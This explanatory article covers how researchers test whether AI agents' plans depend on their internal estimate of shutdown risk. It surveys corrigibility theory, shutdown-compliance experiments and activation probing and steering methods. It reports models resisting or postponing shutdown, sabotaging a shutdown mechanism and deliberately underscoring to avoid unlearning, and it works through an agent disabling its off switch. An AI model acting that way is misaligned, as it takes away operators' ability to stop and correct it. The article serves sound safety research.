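# Testing whether an AI agent's plans depend on its internal estimate of shutdown risk

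## Why unchanged behavior does not show indifference to shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to build an AI agent that does useful work and does not resist when people turn it off. An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task over many steps. It can't finish a task after it is shut down, so staying on helps with almost any goal, and a capable agent has some reason to interfere with its own off switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) describe the problem using a button that the programmers may or may not press. The agent should stop if they press it, try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job. The researchers found no design that meets all of these conditions.

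One early proposal was to make the agent indifferent. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, described a person ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but this would be wasted effort if it valued the explosion exactly as much as getting its way. Armstrong's method changes the agent's utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is, so that when the event happens, the agent gets credit for what it could have expected to achieve without it. The agent then values both outcomes equally, and Armstrong proved that, up to the event, it makes the same decisions whatever the event's probability. When the event is shutdown, this property is called shutdown indifference: the agent has no preference between shutting down and continuing to run, so its plans do not vary with the probability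 of shutdown.

Developers want more from an agent than indifference to shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that an indifferent agent writing control software for construction machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. An indifferent agent may even arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. For example, an agent that prefers a coin to land heads could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Testing for indifference is still worthwhile, because an indifferent agent will not give up anything merely to make shutdown less likely.

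An agent's behavior is a poor guide to whether it is indifferent to shutdown. Soares and colleagues proved that, until it learns whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, their indifferent agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, proved a similar result for events whose probability the agent cannot influence. They call the effect "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a coin toss. An agent certain of tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that thinks heads quite possible but receives the same fixed reward whenever heads comes up, because its bet then has no effect on its reward. Someone who sees only the bets cannot tell the two agents apart, but new information can reveal the difference. If both agents become convinced that heads is likely, the one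 that was certain of tails will change its bet and the indifferent one will not.

### Ignorance, inattention and myopia

Certainty that shutdown will never come is an extreme case, and a language model agent's behavior can also stay unchanged for more ordinary reasons.

An agent whose behavior doesn't change may not represent the shutdown risk at all. A coding agent that never opens the maintenance calendar will not know that its server goes offline at noon, so it will plan its afternoon as usual. Soares and colleagues observe that simple agents are easy to switch off, and that problems start only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button. Good shutdown behavior from a simple agent is therefore weak evidence of indifference, because it may last only until the agent can recognize the risk.

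Inattention is a less obvious explanation, in which the agent represents the risk but does not use it when making the decision. It has read the calendar and would answer a question about noon correctly, yet it plans from the task description alone. This is possible because neural networks can carry information that does not affect a given output. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and changing the internals of language models, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that being able to read a property from a model's internals does not imply that the model uses it.

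A myopic agent values nothing beyond the next step. If it cares only about the quality of its current reply, it will write the same reply whether or not its server will be shut down within the hour. In a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, Dakara and abramdemski describe the extreme case as an agent that considers only immediate rewards, and they list reduced instrumental incentives (reasons to want something merely as a means) among its properties. Such an agent is indifferent to shutdown only in a thin sense, because it is equally indifferent to everything else in the future, including whether it completes its task. Training on longer tasks might remove both the myopia and the indifference. The training method also doesn't establish whether an agent is myopic, since *Open Problems with Myopia* treats myopic thinking and myopic training as distinct.

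### What shutdown tests record

Most current models stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and gave the agents a way to verify that a request came from a trusted operator. Across seven models and 63,000 tests, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in 0% of cases on the benchmark where the other models failed most often.

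When Fable 5 could not verify stop commands, its rate on that benchmark rose to 23%. This may not reflect resistance, because an agent that cannot check a stop command has reason to suspect a trick. Fable 5 also stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files and query results. The increase does show that a compliance rate can change a lot for reasons that have little to do with any attitude to shutdown. A perfect rate can also mislead, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would score as fully compliant.

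Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 write-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a modified version of an environment from Palisade Research. Palisade had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of math problems. In the modified version, the model had to run a command repeatedly to fetch math questions, then submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it received a message that the next call would shut the machine down, so obeying would prevent it from submitting its answers.

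The two researchers counted only an immediate further call as compliance. This was a stricter test than that of Palisade, which looked for successful sabotage. In the original setup, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. In the rest, it mostly tried to submit early, save its results or read the scripts. The researchers then varied the scenario and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the scenario | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
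|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that the operators will wipe the model and install a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

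In 500 runs per version, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown under the clarified instructions or the higher stakes. They too complied fully when the request came after the task.

Google DeepMind attributes the behavior to conflicts in the original instructions, which left the model unable to tell which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation, because when it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote about completing its task or saving its progress. The researchers do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. Palisade's own clarified prompts reduced resistance without eliminating it, and were less effective than Google DeepMind's when the team tried them in its environment.

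This explains the 7% well, but it is much less informative about the 100%. Behavior did not change when the threatened wipe raised the stakes. That result is consistent with indifference, but also with a mild aversion to shutdown that clear instructions outweighed, and with the rate already at its ceiling, a weak preference had little room to show. Gemini also may not have believed the threat. In 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge; among the fewer non-compliant runs with advance warning, the share was 89%. If Gemini also doubted that the wipe was real, its shutdown likelihood (how probable the model takes its own shutdown to be, as encoded in its internal activity) may have stayed low regardless of the prompt. The experiments varied the prompt and recorded the model's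 actions, but did not measure its shutdown likelihood.

A commenter on the post objected that resisting shutdown to complete a task is the very behavior to worry about. Shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so a capable agent can work out a reason to avoid it each time it receives a new task, and an explicit instruction may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. A co-author replied by distinguishing resistance that serves the current task from a general tendency toward self-preservation that persists across contexts. On this view, the results are not evidence of the general tendency. The co-author expects that developers can restrain instructed goals with further instructions, but the commenter expects such patches to fail as training on long tasks strengthens the reasoning for avoiding shutdown.

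The commenter has the stronger argument about indifference. If an agent maneuvers to save its math answers from a shutdown, its plans depend on the shutdown, whatever its motive. The author's distinction addresses a separate question, whether the agent values survival as an end in itself.

Inattention could explain a result in *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026), a follow-up that Rajamanoharan and Nanda advised. Models read a file stating that any model scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would face unlearning instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs and o3 in about 32%. After edits meant to clarify what the user wanted, these rates fell to about 4% and 0%. Gerson and Aditya conclude that the models had misread the user's intent and did not care enough about the consequences to underperform. But one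 edited version also marked the passage on consequences as something for models to ignore, and another moved it to a changelog, with a note that the developers had hidden it from models although the policy still applied. A model that scores normally after such edits may not mind the consequences, or it may have stopped considering them.

Better-designed behavioral tests give stronger evidence of indifference to shutdown, but they still leave other explanations open. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked each of 23 models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its successor. Most of the models favored whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%, which could reflect indifference to replacement or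 a failure to treat the assigned role as its own situation. *Model Incrimination* (2026) makes the point that worrying behavior can arise from mere confusion, and the same applies to reassuring behavior.

### Activations and directions

To separate these explanations, researchers have to look at what the model computes as it produces its answer. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang and colleagues describe each layer as containing an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

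Each block reads the vector and adds its result back instead of overwriting it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. A fact such as a noon shutdown can therefore enter the stream at one word, reach a later position through attention, and stay available to later layers whether or not they use it. The numbers the network computes while processing an input, including those in the residual stream, are called its activations.

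A direction is a vector of length one, in the space of possible activations, that researchers take to encode a concept. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) cites a large body of evidence that language models represent many concepts this way, including sentiment, truth and the refusal of requests. To measure how strongly a concept is present, researchers multiply the activation and the direction entry by entry and add the products. In a toy model whose activations have two numbers, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give a reading of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6.

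The test uses four tools. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. In the toy example, adding twice the direction raises the reading from 2.6 to 4.6. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, which brings the reading to zero. Patching copies all or part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, for instance from a prompt that makes shutdown nearly certain into one that makes it very unlikely.

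### The test in three steps

1. Find where the model represents shutdown likelihood, for example by training a probe on prompts that make shutdown more or less probable. If careful searching turns up nothing, ignorance becomes a serious explanation for the flat behavior.
2. Change or remove that representation by steering, ablation or patching while leaving the prompt alone, and confirm by a separate measurement that the model's shutdown estimate has moved.
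3. Compare the agent's plans with and without the change. If changing only the representation changes the plan, the plan depends on it, and that counts against indifference however steady the agent looked before. If the plan stays the same, the result fits indifference, but an inattentive or myopic agent could produce it as well.

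## What indifference predicts when the shutdown estimate is changed

In the last step of the test, researchers change an agent's shutdown estimate and compare its plans before and after the change. To interpret the comparison, they need to know what an indifferent agent would do, which they can work out from how theorists construct such an agent.

### Why the probability drops out

The model used by Soares and colleagues has three moments: the agent acts, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets its normal utility, the score for its task. If someone does, it gets a shutdown utility, which rewards stopping, plus a compensating term. For any plan *a*, let

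- N(*a*) be the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button,
- S(*a*) be the shutdown utility it expects if someone does,
- *p* be the probability of a press, and
- c(*a*) = N(*a*) − S(*a*) be the compensating term.

The compensation pays the agent what it would have earned by continuing and takes away what it expects to earn by stopping. The expected utility of the plan is then

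(1 − *p*) × N(*a*) + *p* × [S(*a*) + c(*a*)] = (1 − *p*) × N(*a*) + *p* × N(*a*) = N(*a*).

Because the probability *p* cancels out, the agent ranks plans by N(*a*) alone. Changing *p* therefore cannot reorder them, even when one plan makes a press less likely than another. The agent still stops when the button is pressed, because its next action can no longer change c(*a*) and stopping scores best on shutdown utility.

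The prediction holds in an experiment only if N(*a*) stays the same while *p* changes. Most rewritten prompts make this difficult because they also carry information about things other than shutdown. For example, a warning that the server is overheating makes shutdown more likely, but it also suggests that long calculations may crash even if nobody shuts the agent down, and an indifferent agent may change its plan for that reason. Intervening on the internal estimate could in principle avoid this problem, which is the main advantage of working on activations.

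The estimate must also stay below 1. Armstrong pointed out that an agent certain of shutdown would have to calculate its compensation from worlds it considers impossible, which involves dividing zero by zero. The theory therefore makes no clear prediction in that case.

This formula is a useful benchmark even if nobody finds it inside a language model. A model that is indifferent to shutdown, for whatever reason, should choose as if *p* were not in the formula.

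### Two plans and a threshold

Suppose an agent has two plans. Plan A is worth 10 if nobody interrupts it and 0 if shutdown comes first. Plan B begins by disabling the shutdown switch. This takes some time, so plan B is worth 9 instead of 10, but that value is certain. Let *p* be the probability of shutdown under plan A.

An ordinary agent, one that maximizes the expected value of its task, values A at 10(1 − *p*) and B at 9. It therefore follows A when *p* is below 0.1 and chooses B, disabling the switch, when *p* is above 0.1. For an indifferent agent, the compensating term adds 10 to the branch in which A ends in shutdown. A is then worth 10 at every *p*, so the agent always chooses it.

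Researchers can tell the two agents apart by raising the estimate from 0.05 to 0.30. For the ordinary agent, the value of A then falls from 9.5 to 7, so that agent switches to B, while the indifferent agent stays with A.

If the researchers instead raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of A falls further, from 8 to 4, but the ordinary agent's choice does not change because it already preferred B at 0.2. Someone who knew the payoffs would suspect from the choice of B that the agent was not indifferent, since an indifferent agent would not give up 1 to disable a switch. With a language model, however, nobody knows the payoffs. Raising the estimate from 0.01 to 0.08 also leaves the choice unchanged, and this result is more misleading because the ordinary agent chooses A both times, exactly as an indifferent agent would.

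The threshold is the value the agent loses by disabling the switch divided by the value shutdown would destroy, here 1/10. It would be 0.01 if disabling the switch lost the agent only 0.1, and 0.6 if it lost the agent 6. A sound experiment therefore varies the estimate in small steps over a wide range, and repeats this with smaller and larger losses from resisting.

Counting choices over many runs also helps, because language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can produce A in one run and B in the next. Suppose the odds of choosing A over B are *e* raised to the value of A minus the value of B. Raising the shutdown estimate from 0.05 to 0.30 then cuts the share of runs with A from 62% to 12%. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the share from 27% to less than 1%. In the second case, B is the favorite plan at both estimates, but the drop in A's share still shows that the agent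 is not indifferent.

### What each result supports

We can conclude little from comparing plans without a manipulation check, which is a separate measurement of whether the intervention changed the shutdown estimate. There are four possible outcomes, because the estimate and the plan can each change or stay the same.

| | Plan changes | Plan stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimate moves** | Evidence against strict indifference, if nothing else relevant to the plan moved with it | Fits indifference, but also inattention, myopia, or two estimates on the same side of the threshold |
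| **Estimate does not move** | The intervention changed the plan by another route; no evidence about shutdown | The intervention failed; no evidence about shutdown |

A definition from causal modeling explains why the top row is lopsided. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's policy as responding to a variable if some way of setting that variable, in some situation, changes the agent's decision. One clean case is therefore enough to establish a response, but no number of unchanged plans can rule one out, because the next value tried might cross a threshold and change the plan.

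An unchanged plan is still some evidence against the hypothesis that the agent attends to shutdown and cares about it, and the evidence is stronger when the test covers a wider range of estimates. Testing a second hazard for comparison could help distinguish indifference from inattention and myopia. Suppose the agent changes its afternoon plan when its estimated probability that a data source will vanish at noon is raised, but not when its estimated probability of shutdown at noon is raised. Myopia is then a poor explanation, because the agent is evidently planning for the afternoon. General inattention to risks is also less plausible, although the agent might still neglect shutdown risk in particular.

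A changed plan also needs careful interpretation, because more than the shutdown estimate may have changed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a human request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could have very bad results, and that an agent should revise its expectations accordingly. The ideas "people are about to shut me down" and "people object to what I am doing" probably occur together in much of the text that models learn from, so a direction found for one may partly encode the other. If an agent abandons a task when researchers push along the shutdown direction, it may be reacting to the implied objection. In that case, N(*a*) has changed along with *p*, and the result does not count against indifference.

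Even a clean change does not establish the agent's motive. Agentic self-preservation is a much stronger claim than a lack of indifference, and the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that existing studies cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler behavior that the scenario triggers. One study it covers made a harmful action the models' only way to preserve their goal. An activation experiment in the same scenario would have the same weakness, because when a model can only comply or commit sabotage, the experiment cannot reveal whether it would have saved its files and stopped if given that option.

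### Resisting, accommodating and changing tone

Suppose the agent can also choose plan C, in which it saves its work at regular intervals, leaves notes for whoever takes over, and does not interfere with the switch. Saving takes a little time, so C is worth 9.5 if nobody interrupts the agent, but it is still worth 6 if the agent is shut down.

| Agent | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.12 | *p* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
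| Ordinary agent | A: carry on | C: save work | B: disable the switch |
| Cooperative agent that never touches the switch | A: carry on | C: save work | C: save work |
| Strictly indifferent agent | A: carry on | A: carry on | A: carry on |

The cooperative agent fails the test because its plan depends on its shutdown estimate. An experimenter who recorded only whether the plan changed would group it with the agent that disabled the switch. Yet most operators would prefer the cooperative agent to the strictly indifferent one, which never saves its work because it expects full compensation for whatever it loses.

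Everitt and colleagues distinguish responding to a variable from having an instrumental control incentive on it, which means that the agent can gain by influencing the variable. Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers want it to adapt to a user's interests, but not to make the user's opinions more extreme so that clicks become easier to predict. Likewise, an agent can respond to the likelihood of shutdown without trying to control it.

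In this test, a plan resists shutdown if it makes shutdown less likely or later than the operators intended. It accommodates shutdown if it takes the shutdown as given and limits the losses. A change of tone affects the wording of a reply but not the actions. Only resistance is directly worrying, but both resistance and accommodation show behavioral dependence, meaning that the plan changes when only the representation is changed.

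Sorting real outputs this way is harder. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training data that gives models unexpected habits, including resistance to shutdown. An AI judge scored each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it matched a written description of the habit. Graded scores suit shutdown behavior because some actions are hard to place in a single category. A log entry that reads "backup complete" could mean that the agent backed up its task files, which accommodates shutdown, or that it copied the model to another server, which resists it. Pleading with the operators is also more than a change of tone, because they can cancel the shutdown.

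In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, an analysis that looked only for objections in the text would have missed most of the non-compliance on the two programming benchmarks. The agents could stop, ask to postpone, or refuse. Explicit postponements or refusals made up 70.5% of non-compliant responses in recorded sessions with developers, but only 17% and 29% on the benchmarks. In most of the other benchmark responses, the agent issued the next task command.

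Explicit postponements also seem to have different causes. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that the researchers annotated from the developer sessions, the agent accepted the request, asked for no delay and mentioned no unfinished work, but selected the action for postponing. These look like mistakes in using the interface. In another case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its completed fix. It was trying to save work, which is the aim of accommodation, but it delayed complying with an instruction to stop immediately. By the definition above, this is resistance, though mild.

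When a stop request cited Kimi's token budget, Kimi also took it as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Working faster because time is short can be harmless if the operators have only announced a future shutdown, but it is non-compliance if they have told the agent to stop now. Experiments on shutdown likelihood are therefore easier to interpret if shutdown is a future possibility and the agent is allowed time to prepare for it.

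### Other definitions of indifference

An agent can pass the test and still be unsafe. Suppose the process that detects the shutdown signal also slows the agent's calculations, and deleting it raises the value of the task from 10 to 10.1. The strictly indifferent agent deletes the process at every *p*, which disables the shutdown switch. It still passes the test because its plan never varies with the shutdown estimate.

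The construction-machinery example of Soares and colleagues illustrates a weakness of their indifferent agent, which gives up nothing to keep its shutdown switch working. Reviewing such proposals in *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) add that these agents have no incentive to make sure people know enough to give the right instruction.

*Human Control* compares this design with causal indifference, a variant that Jessica Taylor proposed. A causally indifferent agent evaluates each plan in one imagined world where people request shutdown and another where they do not, and gives the two worlds fixed weights. Its actions cannot change the weights, so it has no reason to influence the request, but it has a reason to prepare for one. With equal weights, and with the saved work included in its shutdown utility, plan A scores 5 and plan C scores 7.75. Plan B scores badly because it leaves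 the agent running after a request. The agent therefore chooses C at every *p*.

A causally indifferent agent keeps the same plan when researchers change its shutdown estimate, but that plan isn't necessarily careless. The test can't distinguish an agent that always saves its work from one that never does, because neither changes its plan. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the plan itself.

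Carey and Everitt also propose a standard that does not mention indifference. An agent meets it if it shuts down whenever a person asks, makes sure the person asks whenever shutdown would be better than continuing, and makes sure that shutting it down would cause no expected harm. They prove that such an agent is, on average, no worse for the person than a neutral baseline. The cooperative agent above could meet this standard and still fail a test of strict indifference. However, two of the three conditions depend on what the person really values, which no probe of the agent can measure.

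#### Indifference and sensible bets

Strict indifference also conflicts with sensible betting. Sensible betting requires an agent to prefer the action with the higher expected payoff when two actions give the same probability of shutdown. Indifference requires the agent to prefer one action over another if it has a higher payoff both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how the two actions affect the probability of shutdown.

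No agent can meet both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. One example is an agent that can make shutdown likely or unlikely and bet on whether it will happen. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the outcome the agent has just made likely incurs a fee of 0.1.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Payoff if shutdown happens | Payoff if it does not | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
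| W: make it unlikely, bet on it | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| X: make it unlikely, bet against it | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Y: make it likely, bet against it | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Z: make it likely, bet on it | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

An agent that bets sensibly prefers X to W and Z to Y, because the chance of shutdown is the same within each pair. Indifference makes it prefer Y to X and W to Z, because Y and W avoid the fee and so yield 0.1 more in either outcome. The agent therefore prefers W to Z, Z to Y, Y to X, and X to W, which is a cycle.

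The agent built with the compensating term avoids the circularity by betting that it will keep running at any odds, however poor, because of the "effective disbelief" that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. An agent that adjusted its bets as its shutdown estimate rose would fail a test of strict indifference merely because it was using accurate probabilities. Researchers should therefore distinguish bets on shutdown from attempts to influence it, and treat a change in the bets as weak grounds for concern.

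#### Neutrality about how long the agent runs

Elliott Thornley's proposal, which Thorstad examines, drops the requirement that the agent value shutdown and continuation equally. It calls for agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, even if one of them becomes slightly better.

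With some further assumptions, POST leads to neutrality, which means the agent never gives up something it values merely to shift probability between different lengths of life. Suppose an agent that values paperclips can allow shutdown and make 1 paperclip if shutdown comes early or 3 if it comes late. It can instead resist, which uses effort that would have made one paperclip, so it makes 0 or 2. Resisting raises the chance of late shutdown from 10% to 90%, which raises expected output from 1.2 paperclips to 1.8. An ordinary agent resists for that reason, but a neutral agent allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at each length.

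A neutral agent's plans may change with its shutdown estimate. Suppose an agent can either earn $1 now or invest for $3 later. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late. Neutrality permits either choice, so the agent may invest when early shutdown looks unlikely and take the dollar when it looks likely. Under Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up a plan's value across the possible shutdown times and ignores how probable each one is. Investing scores 0 + 3 and the dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests whatever its estimate.

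Under Neutrality+, as under strict indifference, a clean change in the shutdown estimate should not change any of the agent's plans. Under plain neutrality, it may change how the agent prepares or invests, but it should never lead the agent to give up anything to resist shutdown. Plain neutrality is the better standard for detecting dangerous agents because an agent can meet it and still save its work.

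Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot of reward. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, and scored their neutrality by how evenly they spread their choices over the available lengths of life. In Thorstad's example, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button, and can reach more coins with five. A fully neutral agent presses the button only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares the reasoning behind neutrality to that of a tax dodger who argues that people are better off keeping the money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

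The comparison is fair to a point. A neutral agent would steal $2 for its user instead of earning $1, even if the theft made shutdown almost certain and cost the user a further $100 that the agent would have earned later. The agent would then allow people to shut it down and retrain it, which limits the damage. The coin flipping is less of a problem outside the grid, where an agent can rarely fix the length of its life. Most real choices only shift the odds, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to shift them. But an agent trained with Cullen and colleagues' method might still vary its plans at random, so a test would have to compare how often each plan appears, since a single changed plan could be due to chance.

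## Finding a representation of shutdown likelihood

Before researchers can change an agent's shutdown estimate, they have to find where the model encodes it. The usual method is to run the model on prompts that differ in a single respect, record the activations, and compute a direction that separates the activations by prompt type. Computing the direction is simple, but showing that it encodes the probability of shutdown is much harder, because in almost any text many other things change along with that probability.

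### Matched prompts and recorded activations

Suppose an agent has to clean up a database by evening, and its instructions include the sentence "There is a 10% chance that the operators will shut you down at noon." The matched prompt is identical except that the chance is 90%. Researchers write many such pairs for different tasks, along with versions at 30%, 50% and 70%. Using two-digit numbers throughout helps keep the later words at the same token positions.

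Researchers then run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at the same layers and positions each time. The position matters because the activation at the number itself will encode the number even if the model never uses it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for models' estimates of hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card in poker. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, because information has to reach that position to influence the next token. They chose middle layers, where earlier work had found most of the high-level information. An agent that reasons at length may settle on a plan long after the prompt ends, so it makes sense to record its activations again just before its first action.

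### Three ways to compute a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means, which Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use in its paired form. With *n* pairs of prompts, and h standing for the recorded activation,

*d* = (1/*n*) × Σ [h(highᵢ) − h(lowᵢ)], and *v* = *d* / |*d*|.

In a toy model with two pairs, the differences might be (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting within pairs cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as the database task.

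A linear probe uses all five probability levels. It predicts the stated probability *y* as *w*·h + *b*, where researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimize

Σ (yᵢ − *w*·hᵢ − *b*)² + λ|*w*|².

The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize its training examples. This version is called ridge regression, and the direction is *w* divided by its length. Researchers usually report the fit as R², the share of the variation in *y* that the probe explains. Some of a probe's weights can help only by canceling noise, so the direction that predicts best is not always the direction in which activations move when the probability rises.

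The third method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained SAEs of the form

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*E*(h − *b*))), with h rebuilt as *Dz* + *b*.

The matrix *E* converts the activation into feature strengths, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest. Yap's dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which at most 64 to 128 were active at a time. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the residual stream. Researchers can look for individual features that respond to shutdown risk, or follow Yap and train a ridge probe on *z*, then convert the probe's weights *w* into a direction, *v* = *Dw*. Yap steered with this direction instead of changing the features because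 strengthening a feature has no effect if it still falls outside the top *k*.

It is unclear whether SAEs are worth the trouble for steering. *AxBench* (2025) reported that simple baselines outperform SAEs, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replied that SAEs can do better. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) used SAEs to filter irrelevant features out of the activations before computing a direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering along an ordinary difference-of-means direction for "survival instinct" increased the share of desired responses by 14 percentage points. Filtering raised the increase to 22 points at the best of four settings, but with 50 test prompts, the extra 8 points amount to four responses. The difference of means is a sensible starting point because it has no settings to tune and needs no second network.

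### Separating likelihood from its companions

A direction derived from the 10% and 90% prompts may encode alarm, haste or just a large number rather than shutdown likelihood. To check, researchers write more prompts that vary shutdown likelihood separately from each of these.

| Possible companion | Prompts that separate it from likelihood | Reading expected from a likelihood direction |
|---|---|---|
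| The word "shutdown" | "The operators have canceled the shutdown"; "Your server loses power for good at noon" | Low for the first, high for the second |
| Threat and urgency | A 90% chance that an intruder deletes customer records at noon; a 90% chance of a calm, routine shutdown | Low for the intruder, high for the routine shutdown |
| Another system's shutdown | A 90% chance that the operators shut down a server the agent does not use | Low |
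| The end of the task | The task ends at noon but the agent keeps running | Low |
| Suspicion of being tested | The 10% and 90% sentences, each in a quiz-like prompt and in an ordinary work request | The same rise from 10% to 90% in both settings |

Some of these prompts should give an innocent reason for the shutdown, such as a hardware replacement, so that the direction does not pick up human disapproval of the agent's actions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) uses a training set that puts the model's own shutdown and another process's shutdown in one class. Training on such a set produces a detector for the topic of shutdown rather than its likelihood.

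Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, shows how a probe can fail without such contrasts. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, and it classified nearly all of them correctly. But the probe had learned the layout of a benchmark. It labeled 94.5% of the chat requests as tests after Devbunova rewrote them as benchmark-style questions, and it missed every test prompt written as casual conversation.

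Devbunova next trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The error on reformatted chat requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified all the casual test prompts. This supports crossing the factors, as in the last row of the table. However, both sets of chat requests came from the same collection, so the second probe may have partly learned to recognize that collection. The first probe's failure may also be less typical of larger models, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that context matters more as models grow.

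### Changed numbers and new wordings

If a direction encodes shutdown likelihood, the reading along it should rise steadily as the stated chance goes from 10% to 90%. A good fit to the training prompts does not establish this. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) trained ridge probes to read the size of 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The probes fitted perfectly at every layer, with an R² of 1.0, because each activation had 4,096 entries and there were only 26 values to match. With five probability levels, a perfect fit would be even easier. Researchers should therefore train the probe on some levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and test it on 30% and 70% in scenarios it has never seen.

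The reading need not rise linearly with the probability of shutdown. Cacioli found that the models spaced numbers roughly by ratio, so that 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. If models treat probabilities the same way, going from 1% to 10% could move the reading as much as going from 10% to 100%.

A steady rise could still come from a direction that tracks the size of any number in the prompt. An easy test is to reverse the sentence: "There is a 90% chance that the operators will leave you running." The number is still high, but the reading should now be low if the direction tracks shutdown likelihood. The direction should also respond to "nine times in ten" and "almost certainly", which contain no percentage. Probes often fail when the wording changes like this. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes recovered the size of numerals with an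 R² above 0.998 in one setting but only 0.51 in another. The paper attributes part of the probes' success to overfitting to specific prompt formats.

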